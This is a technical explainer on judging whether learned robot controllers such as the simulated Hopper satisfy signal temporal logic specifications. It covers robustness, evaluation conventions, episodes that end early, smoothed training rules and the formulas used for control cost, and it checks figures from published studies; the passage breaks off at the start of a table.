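# Measuring and comparing specification satisfaction and control cost in learned controllers

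## Specifications, test episodes and the three quantities to report

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that steers a robot, a vehicle or a simulated body and gets its behaviour from training instead of from equations an engineer derived by hand. Engineers can test it against a specification, a written requirement on how the whole movement should unfold, often stated in a formal notation called temporal logic. They run the controller many times from slightly different starting conditions and report the percentage of runs that met the requirement. That percentage depends on the exact wording of the requirement, the test conditions and the number of runs. It doesn't measure how well the controller did its job or how much effort it used, so readers need those two figures as well.

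### Controllers, policies and episodes

A feedback controller runs at regular intervals. At time step t it reads the system's state x(t), a list of numbers such as positions and velocities, and computes the control input u(t), a list of numbers such as motor torques. The system then moves to state x(t+1), and the cycle repeats. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error against a numerical reward, researchers usually call the controller a policy. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) uses the two words interchangeably. A trajectory is the record of one run, consisting of x(0), u(0), x(1), u(1) and so on.

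Hopper, a standard test problem, is a simulated one-legged figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, and its task is to hop forward. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page documents the problem as part of Gymnasium, a widely used library of simulated control problems. At each step, which lasts 0.008 seconds, the controller receives 11 numbers, including the torso's height, angle and forward velocity, and returns three torques between −1 and 1, one for each hinge. The figure starts upright at a height of 1.25 metres, and the simulator adds a random offset of at most 0.005 to each starting position and velocity.

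An episode is one run from such a start. It lasts 1,000 steps (8 seconds) unless the simulator stops it early because the torso has sunk to 0.7 metres or tilted by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). By default, the 11 numbers the controller receives do not include the hopper's horizontal position, so the tester reads the distance covered from the simulator.

### A requirement in signal temporal logic

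Singh and Saha (2022), in *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for Hopper and five other simulated bodies. They wrote a requirement for each body in signal temporal logic (STL), a logic for statements about real-valued signals over intervals of time. The longer journal version, Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, has the same Hopper formula:

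φ = ◇₀₋₁₅ (v > 0.5) ∧ □₀₋₂₀ (z > 0.7 ∧ |a| < 1)

Here v, z and a stand for forward velocity, height and an angle of the body. The diamond means "eventually", the square "always" and the wedge "and". The subscripts give a window in time steps, counted from the step at which evaluation begins. The specification is satisfied if the forward velocity exceeds 0.5 metres per second at some step within the next 15, and if the height stays above 0.7 metres and the angle stays between −1 and 1 radian at every step for the next 20.

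These windows last only 0.12 and 0.16 seconds of an 8-second episode. Singh and Saha intend the speed requirement to hold "from any time step", so the window moves forward with each time step. Evaluating the formula only once, at the start, would check about 2 per cent of the episode.

Singh and Saha describe their safety limits as exactly those of the simulator, which is true for the height but not for the angle. The simulator's default angle limit is 0.2 radians, a fifth of the limit in the formula, and the older Gym documentation gives the same value. With default settings, an episode can therefore stop early because the torso has tilted too far, even though the hopper has not violated any clause of the formula. At one point, Singh and Saha also describe the variable a as the angle of the foot, whereas the simulator checks the angle of the torso.

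The formula's "always" clause is a safety requirement, meaning that something bad must never happen. Here, the hopper must not fall. The "eventually" clause is a liveness requirement, meaning that something good must happen at some point. Here, the hopper must get moving. Liveness in its original sense has no deadline, so no finite test can refute it, because the good event might still happen after the test ends. Singh and Saha use bounded liveness, which adds a deadline, on the grounds that real systems do not run forever. If the hopper does not reach the required speed within 15 steps, the clause has failed, whatever the hopper does afterwards.

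A hopper that stands upright without moving fully meets the safety part but fails the liveness part, so a reader needs to know which part a reported percentage covers. The satisfaction figure that Singh and Saha define covers only the safety part. Some requirements have only one part, such as their formula for HalfCheetah, a running body that cannot fall over. Its single liveness clause requires a speed above 0.1 within 10 steps.

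### How far a trajectory is from the border

STL formulas are built from predicates, which are comparisons such as z > 0.7, using "not", "and" and one temporal operator, "until". The other operators are defined from these. "Eventually φ" is "true until φ", and "always φ" is "not eventually not φ". Every temporal operator has a time window. Li and colleagues consider this a drawback for robot tasks because the designer must set a time limit for each stage, even when its duration doesn't matter, and a badly chosen limit can make a feasible task impossible to satisfy.

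A formula gives each trajectory a yes or no, for whether the trajectory satisfies it, and a number, the trajectory's robustness ρ. For a predicate, ρ is the signed distance to the threshold, positive on the permitted side and negative on the other. The remaining rules compute ρ for a whole formula from the values of its parts. Researchers call the rules in the table the classical semantics.

| Formula, read at step t | It holds when | Robustness |
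|---|---|---|
| x > c | the signal is above c | x(t) − c |
| x < c | the signal is below c | c − x(t) |
| not φ | φ fails | −ρ(φ) |
| φ and ψ | both hold | the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| φ or ψ | at least one holds | the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| always φ, window a to b | φ holds at every step from t+a to t+b | the minimum of ρ(φ) over those steps |
| eventually φ, window a to b | φ holds at one or more steps from t+a to t+b | the maximum of ρ(φ) over those steps |
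| φ until ψ, window a to b | ψ holds at some step s from t+a to t+b, and φ holds at every step from t to s | for each s, the smaller of ρ(ψ) at s and the lowest ρ(φ) from t to s; then the maximum over s |

A positive result means that the trajectory satisfies the formula, and a negative result means that it violates the formula. A result of exactly zero does not show which is the case. A positive value is also a safety margin, because the formula still holds as long as every signal shifts by less than that value at every step.

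Li and colleagues give a two-step example in which a signal must eventually fall below 10 and takes the values 11 and 5. The signed distances to the threshold are −1 and 5. The robustness of "eventually" is the maximum of these, which is 5.

For Hopper, Singh and Saha give the three predicate values at the first step of a simulated run: −0.44 for speed, 0.52 for height and 0.90 for angle. The specification joins the three conditions with "and", so its value is the minimum, −0.44. The hopper is standing safely but has hardly begun to move, so only the speed condition fails. In this example the 2025 paper writes p where the formula above has v, and elsewhere it uses p for distance, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

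To evaluate the full formula, a tester applies the temporal operators over their windows. Suppose the speed peaks at 0.62 during the first 15 steps, and over the first 20 steps the minimum height is 1.05 and the maximum angle is 0.15. The liveness part then has robustness 0.62 − 0.5 = 0.12. The safety part has robustness 0.35, the smaller of 1.05 − 0.7 = 0.35 and 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. The robustness of the whole formula is the smaller of the two parts' values, 0.12, which is positive, so the trajectory satisfies the formula.

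That last minimum compares a speed in metres per second with a height in metres. If the designer measured height in centimetres, the height margin would be 35 instead of 0.35 and the angle would determine the safety value. Changing units can alter the size of the robustness and which clause determines it, but it cannot change the sign, so the yes-or-no verdict is safer to compare between studies than the margin.

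Taking the minimum also means that improving any clause other than the worst one does not change the total, which Singh and Saha call the shadowing problem. This makes the classical value a poor training signal, so they train with their own smoother rule, in which good values can partly offset bad ones. The sign of the smoothed value can disagree with actual satisfaction, so they use the classical rules for testing.

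Linear temporal logic is older than STL and has the same operators but no time windows, so it cannot set deadlines in seconds. It applies the operators to statements that are either true or false in each state, such as "the robot is in the green zone", so it has no built-in margin. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik et al., 2026) uses it for navigation and robot-arm tasks in which the robot must reach some regions and avoid others.

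### From one episode to a percentage

The same controller can satisfy a formula in one episode and violate it in the next because starts vary, and disturbances or sensor noise may vary too. The satisfaction probability p is the chance that an episode satisfies the formula when the tester draws its conditions from a given test distribution, meaning a stated range of starts, disturbances and noise. Guo and colleagues write p as an expected value. They assign 1 to each trajectory that satisfies the formula and 0 to the rest, then average over all the trajectories the policy could produce. Since the tester cannot run every trajectory, they run n episodes, count the k that satisfy the formula, and report the satisfaction rate k/n as an estimate of p.

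If 99 out of 100 episodes satisfy the specification, the rate is 0.99, but the true probability p is still unknown and may be higher or lower, by an amount that depends on the number of episodes n. The value of p depends on the formula and the range of starting positions as well as the controller, so changing either one can change p even if the network's weights stay the same.

A controller can have high average robustness and still often violate its specification. For example, one controller might reach a robustness of 0.1 in every episode, while another reaches 0.5 in 80 per cent of episodes and −0.25 in the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.35, but violates the specification in 20 per cent of episodes. The distinction also matters for training. Singh and Saha aim to maximise expected robustness, whereas Guo and colleagues define the best policy as the one with the highest probability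 of satisfaction.

The word "seed" can cause confusion here because it is used at two stages of a study. A training run is one complete training of a controller from one random seed, a number that fixes random elements such as the network's initial weights and the random actions it tries. On Hopper, a run in Singh and Saha's study took about a million simulation steps, or at least 1,000 episodes. Those episodes do not count towards a satisfaction rate because the policy was still changing during them.

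Testing begins once the weights are fixed. Singh and Saha ran each finished controller on 100 distinct evaluation seeds, each of which sets the conditions of one test episode. The spread they report after the ± sign is therefore the spread between episodes of one controller. A second training run with the same method would produce a different network with its own satisfaction probability, which cannot be measured by running the old network for more episodes. Evaluating a training method therefore requires several training runs, in addition to the many episodes needed to evaluate each controller.

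### Satisfaction, task performance and control cost

Three quantities describe a tested controller. Satisfaction is the rate k/n at which test episodes satisfy a stated formula. Task performance is how well the controller does its job apart from the formula, measured for Hopper by the distance covered or the reward. Control cost is the effort in the inputs, for example the average squared torque.

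Satisfaction and performance can diverge because a formula has thresholds. A hopper that moves at a steady 0.6 metres per second covers less than 5 metres in a full episode, and one that moves at 2 metres per second covers 16. If both stay upright, both satisfy the Hopper formula, so the satisfaction rate cannot distinguish them. A controller that hops faster may also come closer to the height and angle limits. If it falls in the last second after covering 14 metres, the episode counts as a violation despite the excellent distance. Designing for distance can therefore lower the satisfaction rate, while designing for caution can raise it but produce a hopper that barely moves.

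The formula does not include control cost. Singh and Saha define their predicates on the system's outputs, such as height and speed, whereas torques are inputs. Two controllers with identical satisfaction rates can therefore differ widely in effort. A low control cost is also ambiguous by itself, because the gait may have become more efficient or the body may have stopped moving, as happened to some of Singh and Saha's simulated swimmers. High effort does not guarantee progress either, since joints can work against each other.

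Hopper's reward includes a penalty for effort, but with the default weights, the penalty barely affects the total reward, however hard the controller drives the motors. According to the Farama Foundation, the hopper earns 1 point per step for staying within its limits, plus its forward velocity, minus 0.001 times the sum of the squared torques. With three torques of at most 1 each, the penalty cannot exceed 0.003 per step, or 3 points in a full episode, compared with 1,000 points for staying upright.

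## How one episode is judged satisfied or violated

Testers usually judge an episode after it has ended. *Monitoring in the Dark* (2025) calls this offline monitoring, because the whole trajectory is already available, for example in a log file. The tester records the state at every time step, computes the formula's robustness from the log and uses the sign of the robustness as the verdict. Several choices in this process can change the verdict for the same log.

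### From a log to a verdict

A shortened Hopper formula is enough to show the procedure. It keeps the thresholds of Singh and Saha's specification but cuts the two windows from 15 and 20 steps to 2 and 3:

◇₀₋₂ (v > 0.5) ∧ □₀₋₃ (z > 0.7 ∧ |a| < 1)

The predicate values at step 0 come from Singh and Saha's simulated run. The values in later rows are made up, and the hopper falls much faster than a real one could so that the table stays short.

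| Step | Speed v | Height z | Angle a | v − 0.5 | z − 0.7 | 1 − \|a\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 1.22 | 0.10 | −0.44 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.12 | −0.20 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 1.12 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.45 |

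At step 0, the value of the liveness part is the largest speed margin in steps 0 to 2, which is 0.08. The value of the safety part is the smallest height or angle margin in steps 0 to 3, which is 0.35. The "and" takes the smaller of these values, 0.08, which is positive, so the trajectory satisfies the formula.

In practice a program does this arithmetic, but the tester still has to enter the predicates correctly. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) require a robot to return to a central region between −2 and 2 after each visit to a target. They print the region's two predicates as x − 2 and −(x + 2), which cannot both be at least zero. Their program probably had the right signs, since they report high satisfaction rates. But a tester who copied the printed predicates would record a violation in every episode where the robot reached a target. Testers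 can catch such errors by running the monitor on a few hand-made trajectories with known verdicts.

### Which clauses, and from which steps

The hopper in the table satisfies the formula when it is evaluated from step 0, even though the hopper falls at step 6. Robustness is 0.22 from step 1, 0.08 from step 2 and −0.04 from step 3, where the safety window first includes the fall. The episode is therefore judged "satisfied" if the tester evaluates the formula only at step 0, and "violated" if the formula has to hold from every step.

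Both conventions are in use. Singh and Saha define the robustness of a trajectory as its value at time zero, and so do Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems for Real-Time Specifications through Causation-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. To evaluate finished controllers, however, Singh and Saha use two measures that cover every step of an episode of length T:

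- Safety satisfaction (SAT) is 1 if the robustness of the safety part is positive at every step from 1 to T, and 0 otherwise.
- Margin of satisfaction (MoS) is the robustness of the whole formula, averaged over the same steps.

When clauses are evaluated from every step, window length matters for the liveness clause but not for safety. Overlapping safety windows cover the entire episode, so the smallest value over all of them is the smallest margin anywhere in the log, and SAT would be the same with a window of 1 step as with 20. If Hopper's liveness clause were evaluated only once, the speed would need to exceed 0.5 metres per second at just one moment near the start. Evaluating it from every step requires such a moment in every stretch of 16 consecutive steps, so 0.128 seconds without exceeding that speed violates the clause.

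The two measures also cover different clauses, so they can give opposite results. One of Singh and Saha's simulated swimmers has a SAT of 1 in all 100 test episodes but a mean MoS of −0.06. It kept its joint angles within the limits but travelled only 0.25 metres on average, and the required speed counts towards MoS but not SAT. Its "100/100" is therefore not the satisfaction rate of the printed formula.

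### Episodes that end too soon

A formula's horizon is the number of future steps needed to evaluate it. A bare predicate has horizon 0. A temporal operator adds the end of its window, and a conjunction takes the larger horizon of its two parts. Hopper's full formula therefore has horizon 20, the larger of 15 and 20. Nested windows add up, so "always for 100 steps, eventually within 15" has horizon 115. Singh and Saha require a trajectory at least as long as the horizon. Even then, for Hopper's formula, a log with states 0 to 1,000 contains a complete window for only the first 981 starting steps, and the last 20 windows run past the end.

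An episode can sometimes be judged even when the window is incomplete. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) gives an unfinished trajectory an interval of robustness values, from the lowest to the highest that any continuation could still produce. Tang and colleagues build on the same idea. If the whole interval is positive, the trajectory satisfies the formula however it continues, and if the whole interval is negative, it violates the formula. If the interval contains both positive and negative values, monitors of the kind that *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) describes return "unknown".

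In the table, the window that starts at step 4 needs step 7, which is missing, but the margin of −0.04 at step 6 already makes the result negative, so the verdict is "violated". If the simulator had stopped the episode at step 4, where the tilt of 0.28 radians exceeds Hopper's default limit of 0.2, the log would hold only two complete windows, starting at steps 0 and 1, and both are positive. The robustness of the window that starts at step 2 could be anything up to 0.22, so the verdict would be undetermined. A program that scores only complete windows would label the episode satisfied even though the hopper was falling.

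Singh and Saha's published Hopper results indicate how early an episode can end. The velocity part of the default reward, summed over an episode, equals the distance divided by 0.008 seconds, and almost all the rest is the 1 point per step. One of their controllers covered 12.72 metres on average, which accounts for 1,590 of its 2,197 points, so it lasted only about 607 of 1,000 steps. Another covered 0.02 metres and scored 31.9 points, which leaves about 29 steps. The same calculation gives 997 steps for their best hopper, as expected for an episode that runs to the end. Both controllers whose episodes ended early have a SAT of 0 out of 100. If the testers had evaluated the safety clause only at time zero, a hopper that fell at step 29 would have passed, because the window closes at step 20.

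The definition of SAT assumes a full episode, so the tester needs a rule for episodes that stop early. If the simulator stops because the trajectory has broken a clause of the specification, the episode is a violation, provided the log includes the final state. If it stops for another reason, such as a tilt that the formula permits, the log doesn't show whether the full episode would have satisfied the specification. The tester can then relax the simulator's limit and rerun the episode, or report it as undecided. Bozkurt and colleagues avoid the problem by switching off the default stopping conditions, except for safety violations, and letting all remaining episodes run to 500 steps.

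### Formulas without a deadline

Some formulas have no horizon. A finite test cannot refute an "eventually" clause without a deadline, and it cannot confirm "always stay out of the red zone". It can neither confirm nor refute "return to the green zone again and again, forever". Testers therefore need a substitute that a finite log can decide.

The simplest substitute is the length of the episode. Bozkurt and colleagues use formulas with unbounded operators and judge them on episodes of up to 500 steps, so "always" in effect means "for 500 steps" and "eventually" means "within 500 steps". A longer episode makes safety harder to satisfy and reaching a target easier, so the episode length becomes part of the specification. Deadlines that fall after the episode ends need a separate rule. For example, their robot must return to the centre within 30 steps of visiting a target, so a visit at step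 490 sets a deadline at step 520.

For infinite-horizon tasks, Guo and colleagues set the success rate to zero by definition and report the violation rate and a measure of progress. They measure progress with an automaton, a state machine that tracks how much of the formula a trajectory has completed, by counting visits to its accepting states. A trajectory that satisfied the formula would visit these states infinitely often, so more visits in a finite episode are a sign of sustained behaviour. They average the count only over episodes without a safety violation, so the figure for an unsafe controller describes its better episodes.

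For tasks that can finish, Guo and colleagues report the shares of episodes that end in success, in violation, or in "others", which means the episode reached the maximum length without either. The third share can be the largest, as in robot navigation with formulas outside the training distribution, where one method succeeded in 4 per cent of episodes, violated the safety constraints in 40 per cent, and left 56 per cent undecided. Counting the undecided episodes as violations would make the robot look more dangerous than it was, since more often it was slow or lost, but counting them as satisfied would be worse.

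Counting undecided episodes separately also shows how much they could change the result. If 90 of 100 episodes satisfy a formula, 4 violate it and 6 remain undecided, the share that would have satisfied it lies between 90 and 96 per cent. Dropping the 6 undecided episodes gives 90 out of 94, or 95.7 per cent, which is close to the upper limit.

### Between samples and on the border

A log records the state at separate instants. Bozkurt and colleagues define satisfaction using only those instants, because a learned controller receives its observations one at a time. Their verdict therefore does not cover what happens between them.

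Sampling can miss a brief dip below the height limit, so it can only make an "always" clause over a simple predicate look better than it was. It can also miss a brief peak in speed, so it can only make an "eventually" clause look worse. A bound on how fast the signal changes limits the error. If Hopper's torso never moves vertically faster than 2 metres per second, then in the 0.008 seconds between samples it can dip at most 0.008 metres below the lower of the two recorded heights. A sampled height margin above 0.008 metres therefore rules out a hidden violation. If the tester saves only every tenth step, the required margin grows to 0.08 metres.

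Conventions differ on how to judge a robustness of exactly zero, which can occur whether or not the specification is satisfied. At a speed v of exactly 0.5, for example, "v > 0.5" and "v ≥ 0.5" both have robustness zero, but only the second is true. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats zero as inconclusive, while *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021) treats it as satisfied. Singh and Saha's definition of a sound semantics counts zero as satisfied, but SAT requires a positive value.

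Exact ties are rare in raw simulator output but more common after rounding. If the threshold is 0.70 and the log keeps two decimals, a height of 0.704 becomes 0.70 and its margin becomes zero. The safest remedy is to evaluate the formula directly as true or false, without using the sign of the margin. *GradSTL* (2025), a system for training neural networks with STL constraints, has a separate function for this, specified formally in a theorem prover.

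### Why an average margin cannot replace the verdict

Suppose the safety margins at four steps are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and −0.1. The episode fails because the body broke the limit at the last step, even though the average margin is 0.275. In a 1,000-step episode where each margin is either 0.4 or −0.1, the average stays positive as long as the body breaks the limit at fewer than 800 steps.

MoS is such an average. The hopper that stayed within its limits for about 607 steps has a mean MoS of 0.58, not far below the 0.69 of the best controllers in the comparison, but its SAT is 0 out of 100. It evidently kept a good margin for most of each episode and then fell, and the good steps outweighed the bad ones in the average.

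Robustness averaged over episodes has a related weakness, because one severe failure can outweigh several successes. Bozkurt and colleagues give this as their reason for maximising the probability of satisfaction instead of the expected robustness. Their robot must go beyond 3 and stay below 6, so robustness can be at most 1.5, reached at 4.5, but has no lower limit. They still report mean robustness as a secondary figure, after clipping negative values to zero. Three episodes with robustness 1.2, 1.2 and −6 have a raw average of −1.2 and a clipped average of 0.8. Clipping prevents one failure from dominating the average, but a positive clipped average shows only that at least one episode satisfied the formula.

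### Smoothed rules for training

Besides the shadowing problem, the classical minimum has another drawback in training because its slope jumps whenever a different clause becomes the worst. Researchers have therefore proposed replacements that respond to several values at once or change smoothly. The table shows how each combines n values ρ₁ to ρₙ under "and", with the settings that Singh and Saha used (β = 1, ν = 3, μ = 0.3). "Always" applies the same rule across time steps, and negating both the inputs and the result gives "or" and "eventually". Here m is the smallest value, δ is the gap between the largest and the smallest, and rᵢ = (ρᵢ − m)/m. A rule is sound if its result is positive only when the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative only when it does not. The last column gives each rule's result for the failed episode with margins 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and −0.1.

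| Rule | Combined value | Sound? | Failed episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | m | yes | −0.10 |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM) | if all values are positive, ((1 + ρ₁) × … × (1 + ρₙ))^(1/n) − 1; otherwise the mean of min(ρᵢ, 0) | yes | −0.025 |
| Log-sum-exp (LSE) | −(1/β) ln Σ exp(−βρᵢ) | no | −1.14 |
| Softmax | if m > 0, Σ ρᵢ exp(−νrᵢ) / Σ exp(−νrᵢ); if m < 0, m Σ exp(rᵢ) exp(νrᵢ) / Σ exp(νrᵢ); if m = 0, zero | yes | −0.10 |
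| Smoothened-summation-subtraction (SSS) | (Σ ρᵢ − δ erf(μδ)) / n | no | +0.25 |

AGM comes from *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019). It rescales every margin to lie between −1 and 1, then takes the geometric mean. If any value is non-positive, it instead averages only the failures, so successes cannot cancel a failure. This switch makes the rule non-smooth. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) proves soundness for a continuous-time version. Singh and Saha plot an AGM value of −2.01 for the first step of their Hopper run, which is outside the range their printed definition allows, so their code may not have matched that definition.

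LSE is smooth everywhere, but according to *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020), it understates a minimum and overstates a maximum by up to ln(n)/β. With β = 1, the error can exceed the margins themselves. For example, HalfCheetah's 10-step window contains 11 samples. A cheetah that never moves has a margin of −0.1 at each of them, but LSE gives −0.1 + ln 11 = 2.30 and so judges the specification satisfied. A larger β shrinks the error but, as *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2017) points out, reduces differentiability.

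Subtracting a smooth measure's largest possible error removes false positives, so a positive value proves satisfaction. A trajectory that satisfies the formula can still receive a negative value. *Sound Compilation of Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic to Timeless Geometric Control* (2026) does this for a two-part "or" by subtracting ln 2 divided by the smoothing parameter. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) presents a smooth measure with the same one-sided guarantee.

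The name "softmax" covers two different rules, only one of which is sound, so the name alone doesn't show whether the sign of the result is reliable. The sound rule, listed in the table, comes from *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020). The more common rule, which the software library *STLCG++* (2025) offers alongside LSE, is a weighted average that gives the worst values the most weight. *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification* (2022) warns that this average can be positive when the true robustness is negative. For the failed episode, with a weighting parameter of 3, the average is +0.10, while Varnai and Dimarogonas's rule gives −0.10.

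SSS, Singh and Saha's own rule, subtracts a penalty from the mean. The penalty grows with the gap between the best and worst values and is calculated using erf, a smooth function that rises from 0 towards 1. They prove that the result always lies between the minimum and the mean, and that when all the values share a sign, the result has that sign too. A positive SSS value therefore guarantees only that the mean is positive, which is also true of the failed episode.

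The sign can even depend on how the designer groups the clauses, so it cannot determine whether an episode satisfies the specification. For the first Hopper step, with margins −0.44, 0.52 and 0.90, combining all three at once gives +0.13, while combining height and angle first and then adding speed gives −0.08. The two groupings are logically identical, and the classical rule gives −0.44 for both.

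Singh and Saha argue that a reward does not need to be sound. Varnai and Dimarogonas had proved that no rule for "and" can be sound, smooth and idempotent at once (idempotent means that combining equal values returns that same value), so Singh and Saha give up soundness. They reason that a specification may be too ambitious for any controller to satisfy, yet training on it can still produce the desired behaviour with a reward that stays negative. A more relaxed specification could lead to the same behaviour with a positive reward. The reward needs to indicate which of two trajectories is better, and a smooth reward does this more steadily because small changes in movement cause only small changes in reward.

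Their results give the argument some support, since a sound reward was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for safe behaviour. Under the classical test, the controllers trained with SSS satisfied the safety part in at least 99 of 100 episodes on all five bodies that have one. The AGM reward, which is sound, produced a hopper and a walker that failed in every episode.

The argument has two weaknesses. An unsound rule not only moves the zero point but also lets a gain in speed offset a loss of safety. Singh and Saha raise this objection to plain summation, and their gap penalty reduces the problem without ruling it out. The zero point can also matter when a fall ends the episode. If every step earns a negative reward, a controller that falls early collects fewer penalties than one that stays up.

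## How control cost is measured

Researchers use several formulas for control cost. For the same episode, the results can differ by a factor of a thousand or more, so readers need to know which formula produced a figure.

### The mean squared input

Singh and Saha define control cost in two stages. At each step t, they take the root mean square of the q inputs:

CC(t) = √( (1/q) Σᵢ uᵢ(t)² )

They then square these values and average them over the T steps of the episode:

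CC = (1/T) Σₜ CC(t)²

Squaring cancels the square root, so the result is the mean squared input over all actuators (the motors) and all steps. Singh and Saha (2022) gave the same definition.

Suppose two actuators receive the inputs (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0) over three steps. The mean squares over the actuators at each step are 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and their average is 0.25. A plain sum of squares gives 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.5, which is six times as large because it is not divided by the two actuators and three steps. With six actuators and 1,000 steps, the factor would be 6,000.

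Doubling an input quadruples its cost. The input (1, 0) therefore costs twice as much as (0.5, 0.5), although both add up to 1. This measure favours controllers that spread their effort across joints and over time.

### Penalties, energy and smoothness

Gym's locomotion tasks, which run on the physics simulator MuJoCo, penalise effort as Hopper's reward does, but the weight on the squared inputs varies. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, the default is 0.1 for HalfCheetah and 0.5 for Ant, a four-legged body, compared with 0.001 for Hopper. HalfCheetah also earns 1 point per step for each metre per second of forward speed, so the penalty for driving all six motors at full strength cancels the reward for 0.6 metres per second. Extra effort therefore raises the total reward only if it adds enough speed, and the designer sets how much is enough by choosing the weights.

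The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* recommends starting with a control cost weight of 0 when prototyping a new robot and increasing it as needed. Penalties from two studies are therefore comparable only if the weights match. The scale can also differ between versions of the same task. The Farama Foundation's *mo halfcheetah* page documents a two-objective version of HalfCheetah that reports control cost separately from forward reward, and the scale of that cost changed between versions 4 and 5.

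Some designers reward small inputs instead of penalising large ones, so a higher number means less effort. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.ant*, part of a robot simulation library, contains a reward that falls quadratically from 1 at zero input to 0 at an input of 1 or −1, averaged over the actuators. For inputs between −1 and 1, this reward equals 1 minus the mean squared input, so the three steps in the example would earn 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

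Optimal control, the branch of engineering that chooses inputs by minimising a mathematical objective, often uses a quadratic cost:

J = Σₜ ( x(t)ᵀ Q x(t) + u(t)ᵀ R u(t) )

Here x(t) is the deviation of the state from its target, and the matrices Q and R set the weights on deviations and inputs. If R has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the term with R equals 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.25 for the input (0.5, 0.5). The designer can use such weights to discourage reliance on one motor. Only the term with R measures control cost. J also includes the deviations, so a controller with a low J may be accurate and still use a lot of effort.

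None of these figures measures energy. The mechanical power at a joint is torque times angular speed, so 10 newton-metres at 3 radians per second is 30 watts, or 1.5 joules over a step of 0.05 seconds. If the joint isn't moving, the same torque does no mechanical work, so a robot holding a crouch uses no mechanical energy even though its squared inputs may be large. A real electric motor still draws current in that position and loses energy as heat, roughly in proportion to the square of its torque. Predicting battery use requires including both mechanical work and heat loss.

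Energy figures also depend on how the tester counts braking, when a joint's torque opposes its motion and its power is negative. If a joint delivers 30 joules and then absorbs 20, the total is 10 joules if the battery recovers all the absorbed energy, 30 if it recovers none, and 50 if the tester adds absolute values. Dividing the energy by the robot's weight and the distance travelled gives the cost of transport, which has no units and can be used to compare robots of different sizes.

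Other measures assess smoothness, usually by squaring the change in each input from one step to the next. The three sequences below have the same mean squared input but change by very different amounts between steps.

| Inputs over three steps | Mean squared input | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 |
| (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0, 0) | 0.25 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5), (−0.5, −0.5), (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 4 |

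The last sequence reverses both motors at every step, which would shake a real robot and wear out its gears. A smoothness measure penalises this, but it gives a perfect score to a motor running constantly at full strength, so it cannot replace a measure of effort.

### Why two figures may not be comparable

Two studies that report "squared torque" can measure different things, because one may sum it over time steps and the other may average it. The sum depends on the number of steps, and therefore on how often the controller acts. A HalfCheetah step lasts 0.05 seconds and a Hopper step lasts 0.008, so 1,000 steps cover 50 seconds in HalfCheetah and 8 seconds in Hopper. If the control rate doubles but the motors receive the same torques over time, the sum for each second doubles and the mean stays the same.

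Ending an episode early also lowers the summed control cost. If a hopper applies inputs of 0.5 or −0.5 at all three joints, its squared inputs sum to 750 over a full 1,000-step episode but only about 22 if it falls after 29 steps. The mean squared input per joint is 0.25 in both cases, provided the tester averages over the steps the hopper completed. Averaging over the planned 1,000 steps would again make the fallen hopper's control cost look low.

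The tester must also decide whether to record the command or the input that reaches the motor. If a network outputs 3 and the simulator clips it to 1, the squared command is 9 and the squared input is 1. The clipped value describes the effort better, but the unclipped value can still be useful because it shows how often the command exceeds the motor's limit.

Actuators have different scales too. The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page documents a simulated human body with 17 inputs between −0.4 and 0.4. With every input at its limit, the mean squared input is 0.16, compared with 1 for HalfCheetah. Dividing each input by its limit puts both on the same scale. The physical torques can still differ, since a full-strength input might produce 120 newton-metres at a hip and 30 at an ankle. In some robots the input is a target angle for the joint, so its square does not measure effort.

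Many learned policies are random during training. The network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each control input, and the program samples the input from that distribution. For testing, researchers often turn off the sampling and use the mean. If an input has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.3, its expected square is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13 with sampling and 0.2² = 0.04 without it, so the same network has more than three times the control cost when its inputs are sampled.

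### A check on published figures

The mean squared input cannot exceed 1 if every input lies between −1 and 1, but Singh and Saha report a control cost of 16,127 for the HalfCheetah controller trained with the classical reward.

Leaving out the averages would not explain this. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page lists six inputs between −1 and 1 and a default episode of 1,000 steps, so a plain sum of squared inputs over an episode cannot exceed 6,000. Its page for older versions of Half Cheetah gives the same episode length. The table shows the same check for all six bodies. The foundation's *ant maze* page confirms the limits for Ant.

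| Body | Inputs | Input limit | Largest possible sum of squares in 1,000 steps | Highest printed control cost |
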